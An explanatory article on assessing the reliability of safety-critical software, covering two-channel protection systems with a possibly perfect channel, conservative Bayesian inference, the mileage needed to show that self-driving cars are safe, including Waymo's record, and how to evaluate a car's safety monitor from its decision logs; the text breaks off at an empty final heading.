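The system cannot fail on a demand if A handles it correctly, or if B is perfect. The only remaining case is that A fails and B is imperfect, so

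P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pnp of B.

If B failed on this particular demand, the demand would probably be a hard one, and A would be more likely to fail as well. But the fact that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about the demand that has just arrived. Once the pfd of A is known, the first factor is therefore simply that pfd:

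P(system fails) ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B.

With a pfd of 10⁻³ and a pnp of 10⁻², the limit is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

This limit is cautious because it is based on the assumption that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. If an imperfect B handled nine out of ten of those demands, the true figure would be 10⁻⁶.

The two channels may also share a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a shared cause defeats both:

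P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pfd of A × pnp of B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. The result for the example is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving B further achieves little, because even a B that was certainly perfect would leave the result at 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a short account of the model for safety assessors, uses a pnp of 10⁻³ and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

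### When the second channel is a monitor

An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down, so Littlewood and Rushby extend the model to cover a main system that runs continuously and a simple verified monitor that raises an alarm when the main system violates a safety requirement. The pilots or some larger system must then respond.

The monitor can miss a real violation or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Each kind of error has its own pnp and its own limit:

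rate of missed violations ≤ M₁ + a × pnp₁

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + b × pnp₂.

Here a is how often the main system violates a requirement, and b is how often the monitor would raise false alarms if it had a fault of that kind. M₁ and M₂ cover mechanisms that the main system and the monitor share, such as sensors.

Suppose the main system violates a requirement once in 100,000 hours, a faulty monitor would raise a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and both pnps are 10⁻³. If we ignore shared mechanisms, the upper limits are 10⁻⁸ missed violations and 10⁻⁶ false alarms an hour. If a false alarm does 1% as much harm as a missed violation, the two contribute equally to the risk at these limits. False alarms also matter for a reactor if an unneeded shutdown is costly or dangerous.

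False alarms can be very harmful. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays for a while.

The monitor worked exactly as specified, so a lower pnp would not have helped. The condition it checked was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong concept for the match between a condition and events in the world. The match is better in some situations than in others, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

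Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would reveal a problem much earlier and probably cause few false alarms.

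### One doubt behind both numbers

The product rule holds when the pfd of A and the pnp of B are known. In reality, an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one piece of bad news may affect both beliefs. For example, if A fails in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the plant and so made mistakes in B too.

Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability that the work went well, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for A and a pnp of 10⁻³ for B. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that it went badly, with figures of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The averages are

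pfd of A: 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

pnp of B: 0.9 × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻².

Multiplying these averages gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the high pfd and the high pnp always occur together, so the assessor should multiply within each case first and then take the average:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

This is more than eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

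Littlewood and Rushby would include such shared doubts in C, and so count them as certain failure. That works if the doubt is about 10⁻⁵, but here it would make C equal to 0.1 and the limit about 10%, which is a thousand times too high.

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives limits that hold no matter how the two beliefs depend on each other, so the assessor only has to make separate statements about A and B. The table applies the paper's results to the example.

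| What the assessor states about each channel | Guaranteed result for the system |
|---|---|
| 90% confidence that the pfd of A is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% that the pnp of B is at most 10⁻³ | Average pfd at most about 0.1 |
| The same, with certainty that the figures are no worse than 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ | Average pfd at most 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The average and standard deviation of each figure | Average pfd at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
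| 90% confidence in each figure, as in the first row | At least 80% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁷ |

The first result is almost useless, because without an upper limit the 10% doubt could mean that both channels are certain to fail. Adding firm upper limits solves this. If the doubt α is the same for both channels, the formula reduces to

(1 − α) × claim for A × claim for B + α × upper limit for A × upper limit for B.

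This equals the true average in the example, where the two doubts always come true together. That is the worst case, so the limit would be too high for an assessor whose doubts were less closely linked.

The third result comes from raising each average by one standard deviation before multiplying. It gives a sound basis to assessors' informal habit of multiplying pessimistic pfds and hoping that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe this habit in a companion paper on two channels that can both fail.

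The last row follows the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The product can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of the two claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 10% + 10%. The assessor can therefore be at least 80% confident that the pfd is no more than 10⁻⁷, but the limit on the chance of failure at the next demand is still 10⁻⁴. A safety case needs to state which of the two figures it uses, because they are easy to confuse.

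### Turning a proof into a probability

A proof that B meets its specification does not make the pnp zero, because the proof tool, the specification or the unverified parts of the channel may still contain errors. If an assessor put the probability of an unsound tool at 0.1%, a wrong specification at 0.5% and errors in the unverified parts at 0.4%, the pnp would be at most the sum, 1%. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* counts misunderstood requirements towards C, not the pnp, because they can affect both channels.

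Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for the pnp but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. They cite the good record of aircraft software developed to the strictest standards as a reason to think low values are realistic.

In principle, engineers could measure the pnp as the fraction of comparable programs that are imperfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Six never failed in testing, which suggests a pnp of about 78% for programs written in that way. A simpler, formally verified program should have a much lower pnp, but showing how much lower would take many programs. By the 3/p rule, supporting a pnp of 10⁻² would take about 300 comparable verified programs that all turned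 out to be perfect, and 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000. Even then, no finite amount of use can show that a program is perfect, so for now the pnp is mostly expert judgement.

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors would be more willing to state a few such figures than a complete probability distribution, since a mistake would have the same consequences. Zhao and colleagues reply that stating a few figures is still much simpler, and that an assessor who cannot justify even these should not make the claim.

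If verification or final testing finds a fault, engineers can no longer claim that the channel is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel, which is stricter than the usual practice of fixing the fault.

A justified pnp applies to any length of service. If the pnp is 1%, the chance that B never fails is at least 99%, whether it receives a hundred demands or a billion. But Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so moving a perfect channel to another plant could make it imperfect.

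### Almost perfect

Failure-free tests can hardly distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with quasi-perfection in their 2017 paper. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most a tiny number ε. A reactor protection system that faced two demands a year for 50 years would have a 99% chance of handling all 100 if its pfd were 10⁻⁴.

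If q is the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + pfd of A × q.

The first term does not include the pfd of A, because the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B might all occur on demands where A also fails. A value of ε that is good enough for B alone can therefore be too large for the system. If A has a pfd of 10⁻³, q is 10⁻² and ε is 10⁻⁴, the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 11 times the limit for true perfection. If ε is 10⁻⁶, the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

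The benefit comes from testing B. In one illustration, the assessor believes that at least 90% of programs from B's development process are perfect and that at least 7.4% have a pfd above about 0.0014. The pfd of A is at most 10⁻⁴, and ε is 10⁻⁶. The table shows the limits on the system's pfd, each with at least 85% confidence.

| Failure-free tests of B | Chance that B is imperfect, at most | System limit from perfection | Chance that B is not quasi-perfect, at most | System limit from quasi-perfection |
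|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00013% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tests soon rule out the 7.4% of programs that are clearly bad. Up to 2.6% are neither perfect nor clearly bad, and in the worst case their pfds are so small that they pass any number of tests. The chance of imperfection therefore never falls below 0.026/(0.90 + 0.026) = 2.8%. Under quasi-perfection, programs with such tiny pfds count as good enough. The rest of the 2.6% fail more than once in a million demands on average, and 10 million tests would expose nearly all of them.

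But even without the model, 10 million representative tests show, by the 3/p rule and with 95% classical confidence, that the pfd of B is below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The system can't fail more often than B does, so the same bound applies to the system, and it is lower than the 10⁻⁶ in the table. The model adds more when there are fewer tests. After 100,000 tests, the simple argument gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the claim of perfection gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. That advantage depends on the assessor's prior belief that at least 90% of such programs are perfect. The next case, autonomous cars, is about how far an operating record can change such beliefs.

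### Could a learned component be channel B?

Littlewood and Rushby had simple conventional programs and circuits in mind for channel B. Their derivation requires that a perfect B never fails, and that perfection is a property of B as a whole, not of its behaviour on one demand. The mathematics allows B to be a neural network, but few networks could support a useful pnp.

A camera network like TaxiNet could not serve as the channel that may be perfect. It misjudges many images, so its probability of not being perfect (pnp) is 1, and the upper bound on the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no better than the pfd of channel A. The network might still prevent accidents as a second channel, but the bound doesn't include any benefit from a channel with known faults. Even if nobody had found an error, the engineers would have no complete definition of a correct answer to use in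 proving the network correct.

A small network with a few measured inputs is a better candidate. For example, an assessor could reasonably give a high probability to the claim that Christensen and colleagues' collision avoidance networks, with their stored corrections, always match the lookup table. Matching the table would still not be perfection in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, because the table's advice might lead to a collision.

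Engineers have little reason to use a network as channel B in a plant protection system. Verifying the network requires a precise rule for when to shut down, and if that rule is simple enough, engineers can run it directly. A network makes sense only if the rule takes too much memory or time, as the collision avoidance tables did.

A learned component fits better as channel A, where engineers need only a failure probability estimated from tests. Channel B could then be a verified monitor or a simple shutdown rule. If the network fails on one demand in 100 and B has a pnp of 10⁻², the limit is 10⁻⁴ plus C. But if both channels use the same laser and reflections hide an obstacle on one demand in 1,000, C is at least 10⁻³, and no proof about B can bring the limit below that. Giving B a different kind of sensor would reduce the risk more than further verification would.

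## Autonomous cars: how miles driven change confidence in safety

Self-driving cars cover millions of miles a week, so their operating record grows much faster than that of a reactor protection system, which may act only twice a year. But fatal crashes are so rare that that record still provides little evidence about them. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least that safe.

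### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as an independent trial, so the formula for failure-free demands applies. For 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate, a fleet needs this many miles without a death:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for this, if nobody died. If deaths occur, the distances become much longer. For example, estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, and a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

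| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

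The figures in the last row give the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone before the cars go on sale. They add that the human benchmark is also changing, since the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

### Starting from a belief

The RAND calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it drives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to include that knowledge. The assessor states only three numbers about the car's unknown failure rate X:

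- The engineering goal ε is the failure rate the developers tried to achieve. In the main example, it is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate.
- The prior confidence θ is the probability, before road testing, that the car meets this goal.
- The lower limit p₀ is the best rate that any car could have. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

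In symbols, P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p₀) = 1. Many priors satisfy both conditions. Each gives its own posterior confidence that X is at most a required bound p, and CBI uses the lowest.

The basic theorem gives this lowest value. If the car has had k failures in n miles and p is greater than ε, the posterior confidence is at least

L(x₁)θ / [L(x₁)θ + L(x₂)(1 − θ)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

L(x) measures how well a failure rate of x explains the record. The worst prior puts probability θ on a single good rate x₁, between p₀ and ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a single bad rate x₂.

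If there have been no failures, the prior that makes the claim most doubtful needs only two points. The probability θ must lie at or below ε, and it supports the claim least when it all lies at exactly ε, because a car with that rate is less likely to pass the test than one with a lower rate. The remaining probability lies just above p, where a car is as likely as possible to pass while the claim is false. None of it lies between ε and p, because the claim would be true there.

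The lowest posterior confidence in any bound below ε is zero no matter how far the car drives, because all of the prior probability θ could lie at ε. The same is true of the underwater vehicle's damage rate.

### 830 miles or 3,000

Zhao and colleagues point out that the method is most practical for less demanding targets, such as those for farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas. Suppose engineers aim for a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per mile, are 90% confident that they achieved it, and need to show a rate below 10⁻³. Solving the formula for 95% posterior confidence without failures gives

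n = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 830 miles,

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. The calculation is the same for a system that acts on demand, with demands in place of miles.

If 900 of 1,000 vehicles have the good rate of 10⁻⁴ and the other 100 have the bad rate of 10⁻³, about 828 of the good ones and 44 of the bad ones will have had no failures after 830 miles. A vehicle with no failures by then therefore has a 95% probability (828/872) of being one of the good ones.

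The classical method requires about 3,000 failure-free miles for "95% confidence" in the same bound, meaning that a vehicle with a failure rate of 10⁻³ would have a 5% chance of passing the test. Unlike classical confidence, Bayesian confidence is the probability that this particular vehicle is safe, but it depends on the prior. The assessor was 90% confident before the test, and 830 failure-free miles raised that to 95%. A vehicle with a failure rate of 10⁻³ would have a 44% chance of driving those miles without a failure, so the classical confidence is only 56%.

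The table shows how much the result depends on θ. Zhao and colleagues give the car's distances for θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, and the other Bayesian figures come from the same formula.

| Prior confidence θ | Farm vehicle: rate below 10⁻³ | Car: death rate below the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,710 miles | 476 million miles |
| 0.5 | 3,270 miles | 273 million miles |
| 0.9 | 830 miles | 69 million miles |
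| Classical method | 3,000 miles | 275 million miles |

An assessor with a prior confidence θ of 0.5 needs about as many miles as the classical method requires. An assessor who starts at 0.95 needs none, so the argument for θ matters at least as much as the miles driven.

### What could justify 90%?

Zhao and colleagues would base much of θ on a safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop when the main software fails. Engineers can verify this subsystem by conventional methods if it contains no learned components. The assessor would then estimate the number from the share of similar verified systems that turned out to have no dangerous faults, as with the chance that a reactor's backup channel is perfect. If 38 out of 40 such systems had none, or 95%, the assessor might choose 0.9 to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation could then raise the figure.

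But θ is a probability about the whole car. A perfect braking program does not help if the sensors miss a pedestrian, or if the car stops in the fast lane. Deaths caused by other drivers also matter if the assessor counts every death regardless of fault. No car could meet a goal of 1% of the human rate if even a perfectly driven car would be in fatal crashes more often than that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to support such strong prior beliefs. A prior confidence of 0.9 looks much easier to defend for the farm vehicle, whose goal is almost a million times less strict.

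### After one death

A single death affects the CBI result far more than the classical one. With θ at 0.9, the distance needed under CBI to show that the death rate is below the human rate rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical distance rises from 275 million to 435 million. A company that had its first death after 69 million miles and attributed it to bad luck would need about 1.5 billion more miles to regain 95% confidence.

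This is because the death changes which prior most weakens the claim. A car with a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car's rate is not that low. The worst prior therefore moves the probability θ from ε down to p₀. The choice of p₀ had no effect on the result before the death, but now a lower limit of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵ would cut the 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion.

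Zhao and colleagues give figures for two stricter claims. Under the table's uniform prior, every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths so far | Uniform prior | CBI with θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile | 1 | 1.15 billion miles | 3.88 billion miles |
| At most 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile | 43 | 6.4 billion miles | 78.9 billion miles |

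They also list a classical figure of 243 million miles for the first claim, but it comes from RAND's test of an easier claim, that the rate is below the human rate. A classical test of the first claim would need about 1.15 billion miles, the same as with the uniform prior.

A worst-case prior is also the worst only for the claim it was built for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that such a prior does not describe what the assessor believes, and that a different claim needs a different prior. For the farm vehicle before any testing, the prior with 90% at 10⁻⁴ and 10% at 10⁻³ gives an average failure rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. But the assessor has set no upper limit on the failure rate in the remaining 10%. If that 10% sits near a failure rate of 1, the average is about 0.1, more than 500 times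 higher.

Salako and Muhammad also warn that small departures from independence can greatly change the result. The RAND calculation and the basic CBI theorem assume that each mile is independent of the others and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues drop the assumption of no change in a separate theorem for updated cars and new cities.

### Why fewer take-overs may not mean a safer car

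Deaths are so rare that researchers also study more frequent events, such as disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the human safety driver supervising a car during a road test takes over because something has gone wrong. Companies report disengagements, and their frequency has fallen over the years. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the models useful for predicting future disengagements. They recommend using such predictions to plan tests, but not to decide whether a car is safe.

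One objection to judging safety by disengagements is that their number depends on the human as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one misses real danger that happens to pass without harm. Attention may also decline as the car improves. Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles, and the safety driver catches 9 of them. The developers then halve the errors to 5, but the driver has come to trust the car and catches only 3. Disengagements have fallen by two thirds, while the errors that nobody catches have doubled from 1 to 2. A company judged by its disengagements would also have a reason to reduce them without making the car safer.

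Zhao and colleagues also object to extrapolating the trend, because the rate can fall over several years even if some software updates were not improvements. The assessor needs to know about the latest version, and if that update made the car worse, the model's estimate will not reflect this until failures occur.

They do see one legitimate use for a model's predictions, which could help to justify θ if developers removed spurious take-overs from the logs and added the dangers that drivers missed. But developers would first have to show that predictions the model makes with, say, 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely tested such models at that level.

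### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

If developers can't collect enough miles before launch, much of the evidence has to come from cars already in service. A small fleet drives first, and its safe operation justifies a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this confidence bootstrapping. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider it inevitable and propose a way to limit the risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use CBI to calculate a lower limit on the chance of operating without failure over a set future period, and tie each stage of deployment to that limit.

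Suppose, as a simple case, that an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that could ever kill anyone, but has no idea how often a death would occur if it did have one. The chance of a death on the first trip could be as high as 10%, because a faulty car might fail at once. After n miles without a death, a very dangerous car would probably have killed someone already. The worst remaining case is a faulty car that fails rarely enough to have survived so far but often enough to cause a death soon. The chance of a death is then at most 2.6% over the next n miles, or 0.4% over the next n/10 miles.

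These limits depend only on how the next stage compares with the record so far, so a fleet that keeps each stage to a tenth of its past mileage can still grow quickly. Over all stages, the risk of at least one death can still be as high as the original 10%. If the fleet grows in stages, a dangerous fault will probably show up while few cars are on the road, but this helps only if someone is willing to stop the fleet when it does.

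### Waymo's 271 million miles

The newest record comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with those Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

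| Outcome | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and counts them regardless of fault. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the human benchmark comes from police data for the same areas, adjusted for location and type of road and excluding motorways. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that Waymo applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes because drivers don't report them all. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be between 73% and 76%, depending on how Waymo applies the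 32%.

There were only three serious crashes, so chance may have affected the count. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. Even 85% is a large improvement, provided the benchmark is fair.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. Results for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco had 35% fewer.

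To get these figures, the IIHS had to make crash reports comparable, because companies report even trivial contact and human drivers don't. The researchers went through 736 reports from several companies and judged that people would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If Waymo's cars had really crashed at the human rate, they would have had about 203 such crashes, and the researchers would have had to miss more than two thirds of them to count only 64.

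The study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its mileage. Companies must report crashes but generally do not have to report miles driven. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

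Infobae also reports two criticisms of Waymo's figures. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can be used as publicity and to play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Other critics say that comparing new cars with expensive sensors to the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. This second criticism disputes only the cause of Waymo's safety advantage. Passengers are safer either way, but the record does not show that Waymo drives better than an attentive person in a new car.

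It also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drives. According to Auto.cz, it almost never snows in these cities, and the comparison does not account for the time of day.

### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, nearly RAND's 275 million, but there has been a death. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 US rate. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell onto the road, where another car hit him and drove off. Even if this were the only death, the record would be consistent, at 95% classical confidence, with a rate of up to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes motorways and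 country roads.

CBI gives a very wide range of answers. With Zhao and colleagues' goal and a prior confidence of 0.9, 271 million miles without a death would give at least 99.4% confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate. If the motorcyclist's death counts, the guaranteed confidence falls to almost zero when p₀ is 10⁻¹⁵, and to 61% when p₀ is 10⁻¹⁰, which allows for some deaths that no car could prevent. Before looking at the record, an assessor would therefore have to decide how to treat crashes caused by others, because that decision affects the result more than another 100 million miles would.

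Results for single cities provide even less evidence. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, where it would have expected 1.2 from human drivers over the same distance. But human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. At that pace, driving the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated are needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement would take about 55 years instead of 500. A larger improvement could be demonstrated much sooner. If Waymo's death rate were really 80% below the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of demonstrating a lower rate after 580 million miles. A lower death rate could therefore be demonstrated within a few years, but only for a car that is far safer than human drivers and changes little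 in that time.

### What developers must show besides mileage

Such data does not yet exist when developers have to decide whether to deploy a car. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes accepting less statistical confidence at launch if the developer has tested the car as far as is practical, follows rigorous engineering methods and has a strong safety culture. In exchange, the developer must meet stricter requirements for feedback from the road, using measurements called safety performance indicators.

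UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. They must also use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims still hold in service. The standard does not prescribe a number of miles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also calls for a reasoned safety argument and monitoring after release. Under either document, a driving record like Waymo's can support a claim, but it cannot replace the rest of the argument.

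An indicator can provide evidence much sooner than deaths. Suppose a safety case claims that the car comes within a metre of a cyclist on fewer than one in 1,000 passes. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 representative passes without a violation would support this claim. The developer would still have to show that keeping this distance prevents deaths. Otherwise, the indicator could mislead in the same way as disengagements.

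## A car's safety monitor: what its logs must record

A self-driving car rarely comes too close to a cyclist, but a monitor that checks the car's driving plans may make several decisions a second. The log of those decisions therefore grows much faster than any record of crashes or near misses. Salako and Muhammad assess such a monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The planning software proposes a movement, and the monitor either allows it or intervenes, for example by switching to a fallback.

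Let P be the probability that a randomly chosen decision is a false alarm, in which the monitor blocks a safe plan, and let Q be the probability that it is a miss, in which the monitor allows an unsafe one. The assessor wants to show that the total failure probability, P + Q, is small. But the log may record that the monitor failed and not whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss. Without that detail, the monitor can look much safer than the full evidence would justify.

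### From a log to evidence

Each decision counts as one observation, however many camera images and laser scans went into it. The record of a decision needs

- the version of the monitor
- the inputs it received, such as the car's speed, the objects nearby and the proposed path
- the driving conditions
- the decision itself.

Assessors also need a rule, fixed in advance, that defines the right decision. Here, the monitor should intervene if and only if the proposed plan would have broken a stated safety condition. Assessors must apply this rule without using the monitor's own output, or the check would be circular.

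Checking the monitor's decision is easy when it allows a plan and nothing else interferes, because the recordings then show whether the car stayed safe. Salako and Muhammad cite a US trial of crash warnings that recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second, so analysts could later classify warnings as valid, false or missed.

An intervention removes the evidence of what would have happened without it. If the car brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one, or the original plan may have been safe. Assessors therefore have to reconstruct the likely outcome from data recorded before the intervention.

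The table shows four records from a synthetic log, which Salako and Muhammad made up as an illustration.

| Speed | Distance to object | Closing speed | Monitor's decision | Right decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | intervene | intervene (reconstructed) | correct |
| 14.8 m/s | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | intervene | allow (reconstructed) | false alarm |
| 14.6 m/s | 21.6 m | 7.1 m/s | allow | allow (observed) | correct |
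| 14.5 m/s | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | allow | intervene (observed) | miss |

For the false alarm, suppose the rejected plan was to slow down at 2 m/s² behind a vehicle travelling at constant speed. The car would have closed the gap by 7.3² / (2 × 2) ≈ 13.3 metres before matching the other vehicle's speed. That leaves 9 metres, so the intervention was unnecessary. But if the vehicle ahead had slowed at 1 m/s², the car would have needed 26.6 metres, more than the gap, and the intervention would have been necessary. The log records what the other driver did after the car braked, but that driver might have acted differently if the car had kept closing in.

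Waymo researchers have reconstructed events from public roads in this way, and they also model how other road users might have responded. In a simulator, testers can run the same scene with and without the monitor. Either way, the label depends on a model, so labels for interventions are less certain than labels for plans the car carried out. Salako and Muhammad do not include this uncertainty in their analysis.

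The last step is to select the decisions made under one set of conditions, such as one software version and daytime driving at 10 to 15 metres per second on dry city streets, at junctions with traffic lights. In the example, this leaves 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses.

### Four theorems

The assessment uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), as in the calculations for autonomous cars. The assessor is 90% confident that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and needs 95% confidence that it is below a less strict bound b. As in those calculations, the assessor also sets a lower limit, either on P + Q jointly or on P and Q separately (here 10⁻¹⁵ each).

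Salako and Muhammad prove a theorem for each combination of log and limit:

| | Joint lower limit | Separate lower limits |
|---|---|---|
| Failure types unknown | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
| Failure types known | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |

Separate limits need more evidence, such as the lowest false-alarm and miss rates that comparable monitors have achieved.

The log determines how to calculate the probability of the observed record. With k failures of unknown type in n decisions, it is

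(P + Q)ᵏ(1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With f known false alarms and m known misses, it is

PᶠQᵐ(1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᶠ⁻ᵐ.

As in the theorem for cars, the worst prior contains only two possibilities. It gives 90% probability to a good monitor that makes the record as unlikely as possible and 10% to a bad monitor that makes it as likely as possible.

If there are no failures, both formulas reduce to (1 − P − Q)ⁿ. Only the sum of P and Q matters, so all four theorems give the same result and a log without failure types is enough.

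### After one failure

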